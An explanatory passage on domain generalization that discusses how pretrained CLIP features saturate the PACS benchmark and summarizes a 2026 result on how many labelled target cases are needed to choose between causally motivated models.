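Large pretrained models have made some older benchmarks too easy to distinguish between methods. On PACS, which contains pictures in four styles, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy in 2020. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 95.0% for a simple linear classifier on features from one of the smaller versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's training data probably included many paintings and sketches, so a style missing from the PACS training data was not new to the model.

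That paper's method gives the classifier information about the environment instead of removing it. It beat ordinary pooled training in most configurations, but for the largest models the gain was marginal or had levelled off. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, still starts from the premise that carefully tuned ERM is strong.

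Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked in 2020 that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study when causal knowledge still helps a developer who has a few labeled examples of the target. They give two reasons why ERM often wins on realistic benchmarks: the stable features usually can't be identified from the training environments, and they may predict poorly even when they are known.

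One example is skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms as features. The old and new populations differ in skin tone, which changes how one symptom relates to the disease. Nobody knows whether the other symptom is affected. A model could therefore use only the causes, or the causes and the other symptom. The developer trains both models on the plentiful old data and uses a few labelled cases from the new population to choose between them.

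The number of new cases required depends on how much the candidates' risks differ in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that, if Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate and any other, a careful selection procedure needs about

n ≈ log(number of candidates) / Δ

new labelled cases, up to a constant. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number that grows with 1/Δ² instead. For a gap of 0.01, that is the difference between roughly a hundred cases and ten thousand, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The guarantee also requires enough old data and inputs that are not too different in the new population.

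If there are too few new cases to detect the gap between the candidates, no procedure can reliably match the better one, even with unlimited old data. A large shift usually widens the gap and makes the choice easier. When the shift is small, the candidates are nearly equal, so knowing the causal structure helps the developer little.
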